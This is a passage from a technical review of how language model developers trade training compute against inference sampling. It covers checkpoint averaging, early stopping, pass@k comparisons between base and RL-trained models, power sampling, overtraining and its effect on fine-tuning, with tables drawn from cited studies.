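Averaging checkpoints after training also works if the developer saved enough of them. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model of a less common type, trained without any decay. Averaging its saved checkpoints lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.006 to 0.968.

Too much averaging can make a model worse, because older checkpoints move its weights back towards their earlier values. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, tested this on small models whose learning rate had fallen to 5% of its peak. A plain average of recent checkpoints performed slightly worse than the final model, but moving the final model 40% of the way towards that average made it slightly better. They then ended training with the learning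 rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5%, which made the raw final model worse but the partly averaged one better. It therefore makes sense to choose the schedule and the averaging together.

Dremov and colleagues ran four separate learning-rate decays from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the resulting models. The average beat the individual models, but a single longer run with the same total compute beat the average.

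These studies mostly measured loss and ordinary benchmark scores. Decaying the learning rate or averaging weights could also change how varied a model's samples are, and so how much it gains from repeated sampling. A developer should measure pass@k again after either step.

### A checklist for stopping early

1. Before training, estimate how many tokens the model will serve, and decide how many samples the finished model would draw and what will choose among them.
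2. Use a constant learning rate after the warmup, and save checkpoints often enough to average them.
3. Set aside one group of problems for deciding when to stop and another for reporting the result. Choose the patience on a different model or benchmark.
4. Average the most recent checkpoints before each scoring, and draw enough outputs per problem to measure pass@k directly at the values of k under consideration.
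5. Estimate the noise from the spread of the last several scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that this spread closely tracks the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting parameters or data order. Ignore improvements smaller than the noise.
6. Forecast the final score from all the averaged scores, including those below the best so far. Repeat the fit with each point left out in turn, and keep training if the forecasts differ widely.
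7. Find the smallest k that reaches the highest of these forecasts after the verifier has chosen an answer. Check that the expected serving volume is below the break-even volume for that k. If the finished model would also draw several samples, forecast its score with that many.
8. When several checkpoints in a row pass at the same k or a smaller one, branch off a decay from the latest, and keep the checkpoint from before the decay.
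9. Score the decayed model on the reserved problems with the chosen k and verifier. If it falls short of the forecast, resume the run from the checkpoint saved before the decay.

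## Sampling a base model instead of training it with reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for correct answers. The choice between training and sampling arises here too, with the base model (the checkpoint at the end of pre-training) as the early checkpoint and the RL-trained model as the finished one. Instead of using RL, a developer can draw more samples from the base model, or use extra compute to sample from it more carefully.

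RL with verifiable rewards needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with unit tests. At each step, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the checker scores each answer 1 or 0. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, the standard algorithm, compares each score with the average for that question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong.

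### Base models overtake at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions by pass@k. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME competition. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The pattern was similar for programming and for questions about images.

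Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL themselves, using 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH set, and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
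| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps of RL brought most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH by only about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. So a developer who plans to sample heavily might do best to run RL only briefly. When Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six RL algorithms, all six versions beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, by up to 1.2 points. Even in their own data, then, the base model doesn't always score higher at large k.

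A Beta curve through the base model's two scores on each benchmark in the table suggests that the base model needs roughly four or five samples on Omni-MATH, and nine on MATH-500, to match one output from the model after 150 steps of RL.

### How firm the crossovers are

Yue and colleagues read the crossovers off plotted curves. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out two problems with this. The scores at different k are computed from shared outputs, so separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves really cross. Length limits also distort the comparison, because cut-off answers count as wrong and base models tend to write longer ones. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off on 30.6% of its answers and its RL-trained version on 12.2%. That pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one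 at 32,000.

Yang retested the models that Yue and colleagues had used, and ran four others on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| RL-trained model | RL lead at k = 1 | Base overtakes at | Base lead at k = 128 | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 7B (from Yue and colleagues) | 14.5 points | k = 25 | 2.5 points | barely |
| SimpleRL, 14B (from Yue and colleagues) | 14.3 | k = 34 | 1.7 | no |
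| SimpleRL, 32B (from Yue and colleagues) | 14.8 | k = 34 | 2.1 | no |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 7.6 | k = 22 | 2.0 | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 11.4 | k = 25 | 2.1 | yes |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3.7 | k = 15 | 0.1 | no |
| AceReason, 7B | 5.3 | never | none | no |

Some crossovers are real, but the base model's lead is small and appears only after a dozen or more samples. With eight samples each, the RL-trained model is ahead in every row. The base model's lead at higher sample counts is the reverse of the Pythia comparison, where the finished model led at nearly every equal k.

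Yang traces the late loss to a small group of problems. Of the 1,060 problems, each of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models failed all 128 tries on 33 that the base model had solved at least once. Without those 33, the crossover disappears. Cut-off answers did not cause the failures, since the models finished nearly all of their answers. More than half the time, they gave the same wrong answer. RL also affected problems unevenly. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries, but after RL the model solved one in 105 tries and the other in none.

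Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem. All four versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind, but at k = 4,096 the gap was only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. A version trained on worked solutions instead stayed ahead of the base model throughout. GRPO had cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4.

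### Whether RL adds abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more reliable at what it could already do and adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this, finding that some problems the base model failed in all 256 tries become solvable during RL. Average pass@256 still falls because losses on problems the base model could already solve outweigh these gains.

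*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why the results conflict. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Most studies of crossovers use school and competition mathematics, which pre-training data covers heavily.

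*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large gain from RL on a more specialised task, writing formal specifications for programs. After RL, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 tries, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model did worse with 256 samples than the RL-trained model did with eight, so no realistic amount of sampling would have replaced the training on this task.

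Small tests are weak evidence about whether RL expands what a model can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that it does not, after pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is a difference of one problem.

### Power sampling

If RL mostly makes likely answers more likely, a sampling algorithm might be able to do the same at inference. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try this with power sampling, which aims to produce each answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the base model gives to the whole answer. At α = 4, which worked best, an answer with twice the base-model probability of another would come up 16 times as often.

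Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, whereas power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that starts an easy sum by planning 40% of the time and guessing 60% of the time. It is right 95% of the time after planning and 55% after guessing, or 71% overall. At a temperature of 0.25, it guesses 83.5% of the time, and its accuracy rises only to 74%. With power sampling, which here raises the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, the planned, correct answer is the most common one, and accuracy rises to 86%. This works only because the most probable answer is right. If it were wrong, power sampling would make the wrong answer more common.

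Nobody can draw from p^α directly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

1. Write the first block of 192 tokens with the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Calculate (p(new)/p(old))^4 × q(old)/q(new), where q is the probability that the rewriting step produces that version. Keep the new version if the result is at least 1. Otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the result.
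4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then fix the text, write the next block, and continue until the answer is complete.

Rewriting is more likely to produce some versions than others, and the factor q(old)/q(new) corrects for this. The method needs no verifier and returns a single answer.

Each rewrite replaces half of the text so far on average, so compute grows with the square of the answer's length. Karan and Du estimate that an answer of 679 tokens, their average on MATH-500, requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But their estimate simplifies a sum in a way that is accurate only for answers many blocks long. The full sum gives about 14 times for 679 tokens and more than 40 times for their limit of 3,072 tokens. Using two rewrites per block instead of ten lowers accuracy by at most 3 or 4 points and takes about four times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

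### A faster version

Ji and colleagues proved that the next token's probability under p^α is proportional to its low-temperature probability times a factor that measures how probable the continuations after that token are. Their program estimates this factor for each of the eight most probable tokens by sampling eight continuations and using their probabilities. It then picks one of the eight tokens and moves on without revising earlier ones.

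For a Qwen mathematics model on MATH-500, this cut the average time per question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. In the least favourable case, it cut the time from 0.63 minutes to 0.25. The saving in FLOPs may be much smaller, or there may be none, because the 64 continuations run in parallel. If each continuation were as long as a block, the program would generate about 64 tokens for every token it kept, more than the original method generates.

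### Scores against RL

Both groups compare power sampling with GRPO training on MATH problems. All scores are for one final answer per question.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Faster version | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 60.4% | 53.7% |
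| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 40.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | not tested | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | not tested | 13.4% |
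| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | not tested | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, where its training applies directly, RL scores 3 to 4 points higher than power sampling for the two Qwen models. Power sampling scores higher on HumanEval, but the RL training had covered only mathematics. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, RL barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval mostly reflects a bad RL run. The GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a one-point difference is two questions. The two Qwen models also have identical scores with ordinary sampling on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

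Lowering the temperature gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three-quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH-500 and HumanEval, with no extra compute. Ji and colleagues also found that a majority vote among 16 ordinary samples from that model scored 78.9% on MATH-500. This beats both versions of power sampling and matches GRPO, and it uses about as many tokens as the original version of power sampling.

Sharpening helps less if a model has already been trained with RL. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the faster version of the sampling method raised the base model's score by 10.2 points on MATH-500 and 7.2 on HumanEval, but raised the RL-trained model's score by only 1.0 and 2.5. On GPQA, however, it raised both models' scores by 3.1 points.

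Power sampling also keeps more variety than RL. When Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 questions, 62.5% of the answers were duplicates with their method, compared with 83.3% after GRPO and 58.3% at low temperature. At k of 8 or more, their method's pass@k stays close to the base model's, while the RL-trained model's falls behind.

### What rewards for correctness add

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separates the two effects by running the same RL procedure with different rewards. One version rewards correct answers, and another rewards answers to which the base model assigns high probability, which is sharpening without information about correctness. The paper compares both with power sampling.

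On models with about 3 billion parameters and moderately hard problems, power sampling performed about as well as reinforcement learning (RL). With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 65.8% on MATH-500 and 30.7% on Minerva, compared with 66.9% and 27.2% for RL with correctness rewards. It did less well against RL with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder competitions, including the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

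| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| RL rewarding probable answers | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| RL rewarding correct answers | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary sampling, pass@16 | 45.6% | 40.0% | 21.1% |
| RL rewarding correct answers, pass@16 | 66.7% | 52.2% | 32.2% |

Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a difference of 2 or 3 points means little, but the model trained with correctness rewards scored higher on all three, and by a wide margin at k = 16 as well. The base model would need many more than 16 samples to match it, if it ever could.

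Using RL to reward probable answers fails because every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the most probable answers are short, often too short to contain the reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 1.9% on MATH-500 by the end of training, compared with 44.5% when Mittal and colleagues made it write answers of a fixed length during training. Stopping the RL early also avoided the collapse, and on the 4-billion-parameter model it beat ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening at inference helps partly because limited compute keeps it from reaching the true optimum. If so, giving power sampling more compute could eventually make its answers worse.

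Mittal and colleagues also timed the methods. Beam search took only a little longer than ordinary sampling, but power sampling took so much longer that they consider it unsuitable for efficient inference.

### Training for the number of samples

A developer who knows how many samples each question will get can train for that number. Ordinary training keeps pushing up the success rate on questions the model already solves half the time, although eight samples would almost always solve them. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, multiply each question's RL update by the slope of pass@N:

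weight = N(1 − p)^(N − 1)

where N is the planned number of samples and p is the success rate. With N = 8, a question the model solves half the time gets a sixteenth of the usual weight, and one it solves once in a hundred tries gets 7.5 times the usual weight. They derive a similar weight for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and tested it on MATH with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

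| Trained for | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (ordinary) | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 40.3% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

The model trained for 64 samples is worse than the ordinary one at k = 1 and k = 4 and better from k = 8 on. Standard errors are about 2 points, so the differences at small k could be noise, but the 7.8-point gain at k = 64 probably isn't. The model trained for 16 samples needs only 32 to match the ordinary model's score with 64, which halves the inference compute for that score without adding training compute. In RL, training for 16 samples raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. Training for majority voting also improved the majority-vote score, but by only 2.3 points with 64 samples. A developer who later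 serves one answer per question to save compute would have been better off with ordinary training.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) protect diversity by adding a reward bonus for answers whose internal representations in the model differ from those of the other answers in the group. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well with 80 samples as GRPO did with 256.

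### When skipping RL saves compute

Yue and colleagues' RL run is small enough to add up by hand. Each step used 128 questions with 8 answers each, so the first 150 steps produced 153,600 answers. Generating a token and then training on it takes as much compute as generating four. If users' answers are about as long as the training answers, both model size and answer length cancel from the break-even formula, and skipping RL saves compute for up to

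4 × 153,600/(λ − 1) answers,

where λ is again the inference multiplier. The table uses the nine samples estimated for MATH-500 and the costs of the two other methods, which came close to GRPO on MATH-500 with a related Qwen model.

| Replacement for RL | λ | Break-even answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine samples and a perfect checker | 9 | 77,000 |
| Power sampling | 14 | 47,000 |
| Majority vote among 16 samples | 16 | 41,000 |

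Stopping TinyLlama's pre-training early saved enough compute for the extra samples on about 1.6 billion answers. Skipping this RL run saves enough for only tens of thousands, because RL processed perhaps 100 million tokens and pre-training processes trillions. An RL run with a thousand times as many answers would raise the break-even volume to 77 million answers, which a popular service could still reach quickly. Karan and Du point out that RL often needs many trial runs to find stable settings, and ten such runs would raise the break-even volume tenfold.

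If a team already plans to draw 256 samples per question and has a perfect checker, λ is 1 and no break-even volume applies. In Yue and colleagues' run, the base model did slightly better than the RL-trained one on Omni-MATH under these conditions, so the RL training would have been wasted. A team searching for formal proofs of a few hard statements is in this position if its base model saw plenty of similar material in pre-training.

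## Training a smaller model for longer instead

A developer who expects to draw many samples can choose a different model size before training starts. Roberts and colleagues worked out which size is best, and they recommend training a smaller model on far more text than usual and sampling it more often. This seems to contradict early stopping as Amer and colleagues study it, where the model's size is given and it is trained on less text.

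### The Chinchilla rule

A training budget of 6ND FLOPs can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split and fitted the results with

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The fitted loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model lowers the A term and raises the B term. The loss is lowest where α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, because a small change in size then changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. The fitted values of α and β were close, at 0.34 and 0.28, so parameters and tokens should grow at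 similar rates as the budget grows.

This is where the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from. Training a model with N parameters by this rule takes 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. A budget of 10^21 FLOPs suits a model with 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion training tokens, and four times the budget suits a model twice as large with twice the tokens. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained this way, outperformed much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

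Many developers now go far past that ratio, which is called overtraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 13 times the recommended number of tokens. (The figure of about 290 that Roberts and colleagues give for the same model is its number of tokens per parameter.) The most extreme example in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is Qwen2-0.5B, which Alibaba trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the recommended number. An overtrained model has a higher loss than the best model with the same training compute, but it is smaller, so it takes less compute per token to run.

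### Counting the expected demand

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss instead and looked for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2NV,

where V is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime.

In Sardana and colleagues' main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla formula and expects V to be 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss by training on more text, and serving it takes 2.4 × 10^22 fewer FLOPs. The paper reports a total saving of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 17%, so the longer training must take about 0.7 × 10^22 more. Training the smaller model for longer therefore saves compute only above a break-even volume of about 0.6 trillion tokens, whereas early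 stopping saves compute only below its break-even volume.

The more tokens a model will process after training, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data. To match a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and serve 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%. If the model will process far fewer tokens than it trains on, the Chinchilla split between model size and data remains close to the best.

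In this formula, a model's loss can't fall below E + A/N^α however much text it trains on, which limits how small the model can be. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with less than about a tenth of the parameters can never match the larger model's loss. An earlier estimate by De Vries put the limit at about 30% of the parameters.

Sardana and colleagues looked for such a limit by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the other models' losses were still falling at the end of their longest runs, which used at most 1,000. But the loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts when its constants are fitted only to runs of ordinary length, and none of the fitted curves described the smallest model's longest runs well. A developer who relies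 on the standard constants will therefore overestimate how much extra text reduces the loss.

Their method also requires a forecast of demand before training begins, and it assumes that each request gets one output.

### Choosing size, tokens and samples together

Roberts and colleagues allow several outputs per request. They look for the N, D and k that give the best pass@k within two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget

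2Nk ≤ inference budget per served token.

Training and inference compute both depend on the model size N, so with fixed budgets a smaller model can train on more text and draw more samples. The table shows how much text and how many samples the experiments' budgets of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs for training and 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per served token allow.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples per question |
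|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
| 84 million | 51 billion | 600 | 12 |
| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 7 |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2 |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1 |

Every row takes about the same compute to train and the same compute to serve, so the best row doesn't depend on how many answers the developer expects to serve.

To see how far sampling shifts the best size, add the term G/k^γ for samples to the loss formula. The loss is now lowest where

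α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ.

A larger A term has to balance the new term on the right, which requires a smaller model. Suppose all three exponents are 0.5, the A and B terms are both 0.3 for the Chinchilla-optimal model, and G is 1.5 with one sample. Making the model x times smaller gives it x times the tokens and x times the samples. The three terms add up to 0.3√x + (0.3 + 1.5)/√x, which is lowest at x = 6. The best model is a sixth of the size, trains on six times as many tokens and draws six samples. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is 36 times as high, about 720 instead of 20.

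Roberts and colleagues also used a second forecasting method, which estimates a Beta distribution of success rates across questions from the predicted loss and calculates pass@k from that distribution. Under both methods, the recommended models were much smaller and more overtrained than under the Chinchilla rule, especially with the Beta method. The recommendations changed little between inference budgets.

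They extended the forecasts to training budgets of 10^25 FLOPs, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs. At that scale, a developer may not have enough text. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs at 3,100 tokens per parameter would have 23 billion parameters and need 72 trillion training tokens, twice the number Amer and colleagues list for Qwen3. Lee and colleagues also warn that the supply of useful data limits how far overtraining can go.

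### What the small models showed

Roberts and colleagues tested 106 small models on eight tasks. They took 85 of the models from an earlier scaling study and trained the 21 overtrained ones themselves. Four of the tasks were public benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The other four were sets of 1,000 short completions written by GPT-5 and Claude, covering basic knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and where things are.

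The loss formula and the Beta method were each fitted to the other 85 models and then used to predict the overtrained ones. The loss formula had an error of 2.8% and the Beta method 8.4%. Both tended to predict better results than the overtrained models achieved, and Sardana and colleagues found the same bias in the Chinchilla formula.

At the budgets in the table, the best overtrained model beat the Chinchilla baseline on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model had a pass@k of 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the 455-million-parameter baseline. On the arithmetic task, it scored 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the 901-million-parameter baseline. On other tasks both scores were tiny, such as 0.14% for the best overtrained model and 0.07% for the baseline on the easier set of ARC science questions.

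LAMBADA gives the fairest comparison because its baseline was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule. On five of the other tasks, the baseline was the 901-million-parameter model, which was trained on only five tokens per parameter. The training recipe may also have hurt the larger models. Roberts and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.003, for every size, whereas Biderman and colleagues lowered it from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.00012 for the largest.

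The bigger limitation is that the models did not generate any answers. Calculating pass@k from the probability of the correct answer assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. On LAMBADA, a pass@27 of 49.9% means that 27 guesses at a single word include the right one about half the time, but someone who could identify the right guess would have little need for the model.

A weaker verifier would hurt the small model most. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the 37-million-parameter model had a pass@27 of 1.4%, and the 901-million-parameter model scored 0.3% with one sample. The small model could have reached 1.4% with an average success rate of only 0.05% per sample, a sixth of the larger model's. Nearly all of its 27 answers would then be wrong, and a majority vote could not pick out the few correct ones. The evidence supports using small overtrained models for tasks with a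 reliable check that takes little compute. This is untested above a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues leave larger scales to future work.

### How this fits with early stopping

If a request is nearly all output, the total compute for training a model and serving V tokens with k samples each is

N × (6D + 2kV).

Early stopping keeps N fixed, lowers D and raises k. Sardana and colleagues keep k at 1, lower N and raise D. Roberts and colleagues lower N and raise both D and k, so that ND and Nk stay the same. Their smaller model can train on more text with the same training compute. A developer can therefore agree with them and still think that a model of a given size has trained for long enough.

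TinyLlama is an example of how both can be right. To find out what would happen, Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained this small model on far more text than the scaling laws suggest, and Amer and colleagues later tested early stopping on it. The table compares TinyLlama's ratio of training tokens to parameters with Pythia's.

| Model | Tokens per parameter, early checkpoint | Tokens per parameter, end of run |
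|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 137 | 1,800 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 168 | 300 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 60 | 107 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 24 | 43 |
| Pythia, 12 billion (not tested) | 14 | 25 |

TinyLlama's early checkpoint, taken 7.56% of the way through the run, was already trained at about seven times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The true ratio may be higher. Amer and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for the full run, but their HumanEval score for the finished model, 9.15%, matches the one Zhang and colleagues report for the first version of TinyLlama, which was trained on 3 trillion. If Amer and colleagues used that version, the early checkpoint had about 206 tokens per parameter and the finished model about 2,700.

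Based on the 2-trillion figure, the early checkpoint took about 10^21 FLOPs to train. For that much compute, the Chinchilla rule recommends a model with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 58 billion tokens. The checkpoint has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 151 billion tokens, so it is already a smaller model trained for longer than the rule recommends.

Under Roberts and colleagues' advice, a developer with that budget would train an even smaller model for longer. The developer could train a model with 300 million parameters on about 560 billion tokens, then draw 29 samples from it with the compute that TinyLlama uses for eight. Neither group compared these options, and the smaller model might be too weak to gain much from sampling. Zhang and colleagues found that even the 1-billion-parameter Pythia solved only 1.83% of HumanEval with one output.

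Early stopping suits Pythia's larger models less well. At step 80,000, the 12-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 14 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 20 learn less per FLOP. A developer willing to use only as much compute as those 80,000 steps took would do better to train a model with about 10 billion parameters to the end.

The number of tokens per parameter does not fully predict how a model responds to early stopping. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia had the most tokens per parameter of the three models Amer and colleagues tested, yet its early checkpoint needed the most extra samples on HumanEval. However, it solved so few problems that chance may explain the difference.

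### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

Springer and colleagues found that overtraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a set of conversations. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints trained on more text performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

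Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. To find the cause, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and added random noise to the finished parameters. Noise of the same size did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Beyond some point, the added harm outweighed the gain from the extra text. Fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters, had a similar effect. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

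OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. TinyLlama's full run is close to the range where OLMo-1B declined, and its early checkpoint is far below it. A developer who plans to fine-tune a small model may therefore have another reason to stop early. The 37-million-parameter model that did best for Roberts and colleagues, at 3,100 tokens per parameter, is well inside the range where OLMo-1B declined.

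**Later explanations.** Two studies trace the fragility to the loss becoming sharper, which means that it rises faster as the parameters move away from where training left them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

rise in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness in that direction.

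Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem more to the falling learning rate than to the amount of training text. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B were both trained with a constant learning rate followed by a final decay. In both, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and jumped when the decay began. SmolLM3-3B checkpoints also began to lose more general ability when fine-tuned once the decay had started. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing does not prove the decay was the cause.

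If they are right, a checkpoint taken before the decay should be easier to fine-tune than one taken after it, even though the later one scores better before fine-tuning. In a 60-million-parameter model, Watts and colleagues found that pre-training loss was lowest when the decay took up 20% of the run, but the model kept the most ability after fine-tuning when the decay took up 5%, the shortest they tried. A developer who branches off a decay to finish an early-stopped model should therefore choose the decay's length by the model's scores after fine-tuning.

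Watts and colleagues also tested an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss. Using it throughout a run roughly doubles training compute, but using it only during the decay adds about 10%. They used it to train OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens after its original 4 trillion. The model then lost 31% less general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics, but no less when fine-tuned on music data. It also lost 40% less when they compressed its parameters to 4 bits each, a common way to make serving cheaper. In their small models, this compression did much more damage after very long training. That weakens the case for overtraining, since the reason to overtrain is to make serving cheaper.

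A developer can also reduce the damage from overtraining during fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less degradation when the training objective shifts gradually from general text to instructions, or when training includes some general text throughout. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task.

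Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on three question-answering tasks. The table gives pass@k after fine-tuning for the best overtrained model and the Chinchilla baseline, at the same two budgets as before. For the last column, they computed the fine-tuning loss only on the answers.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
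| OpenBookQA | 1.4% against 0.30% | 2.8% against 0.45% | 2.6% against 0.38% |
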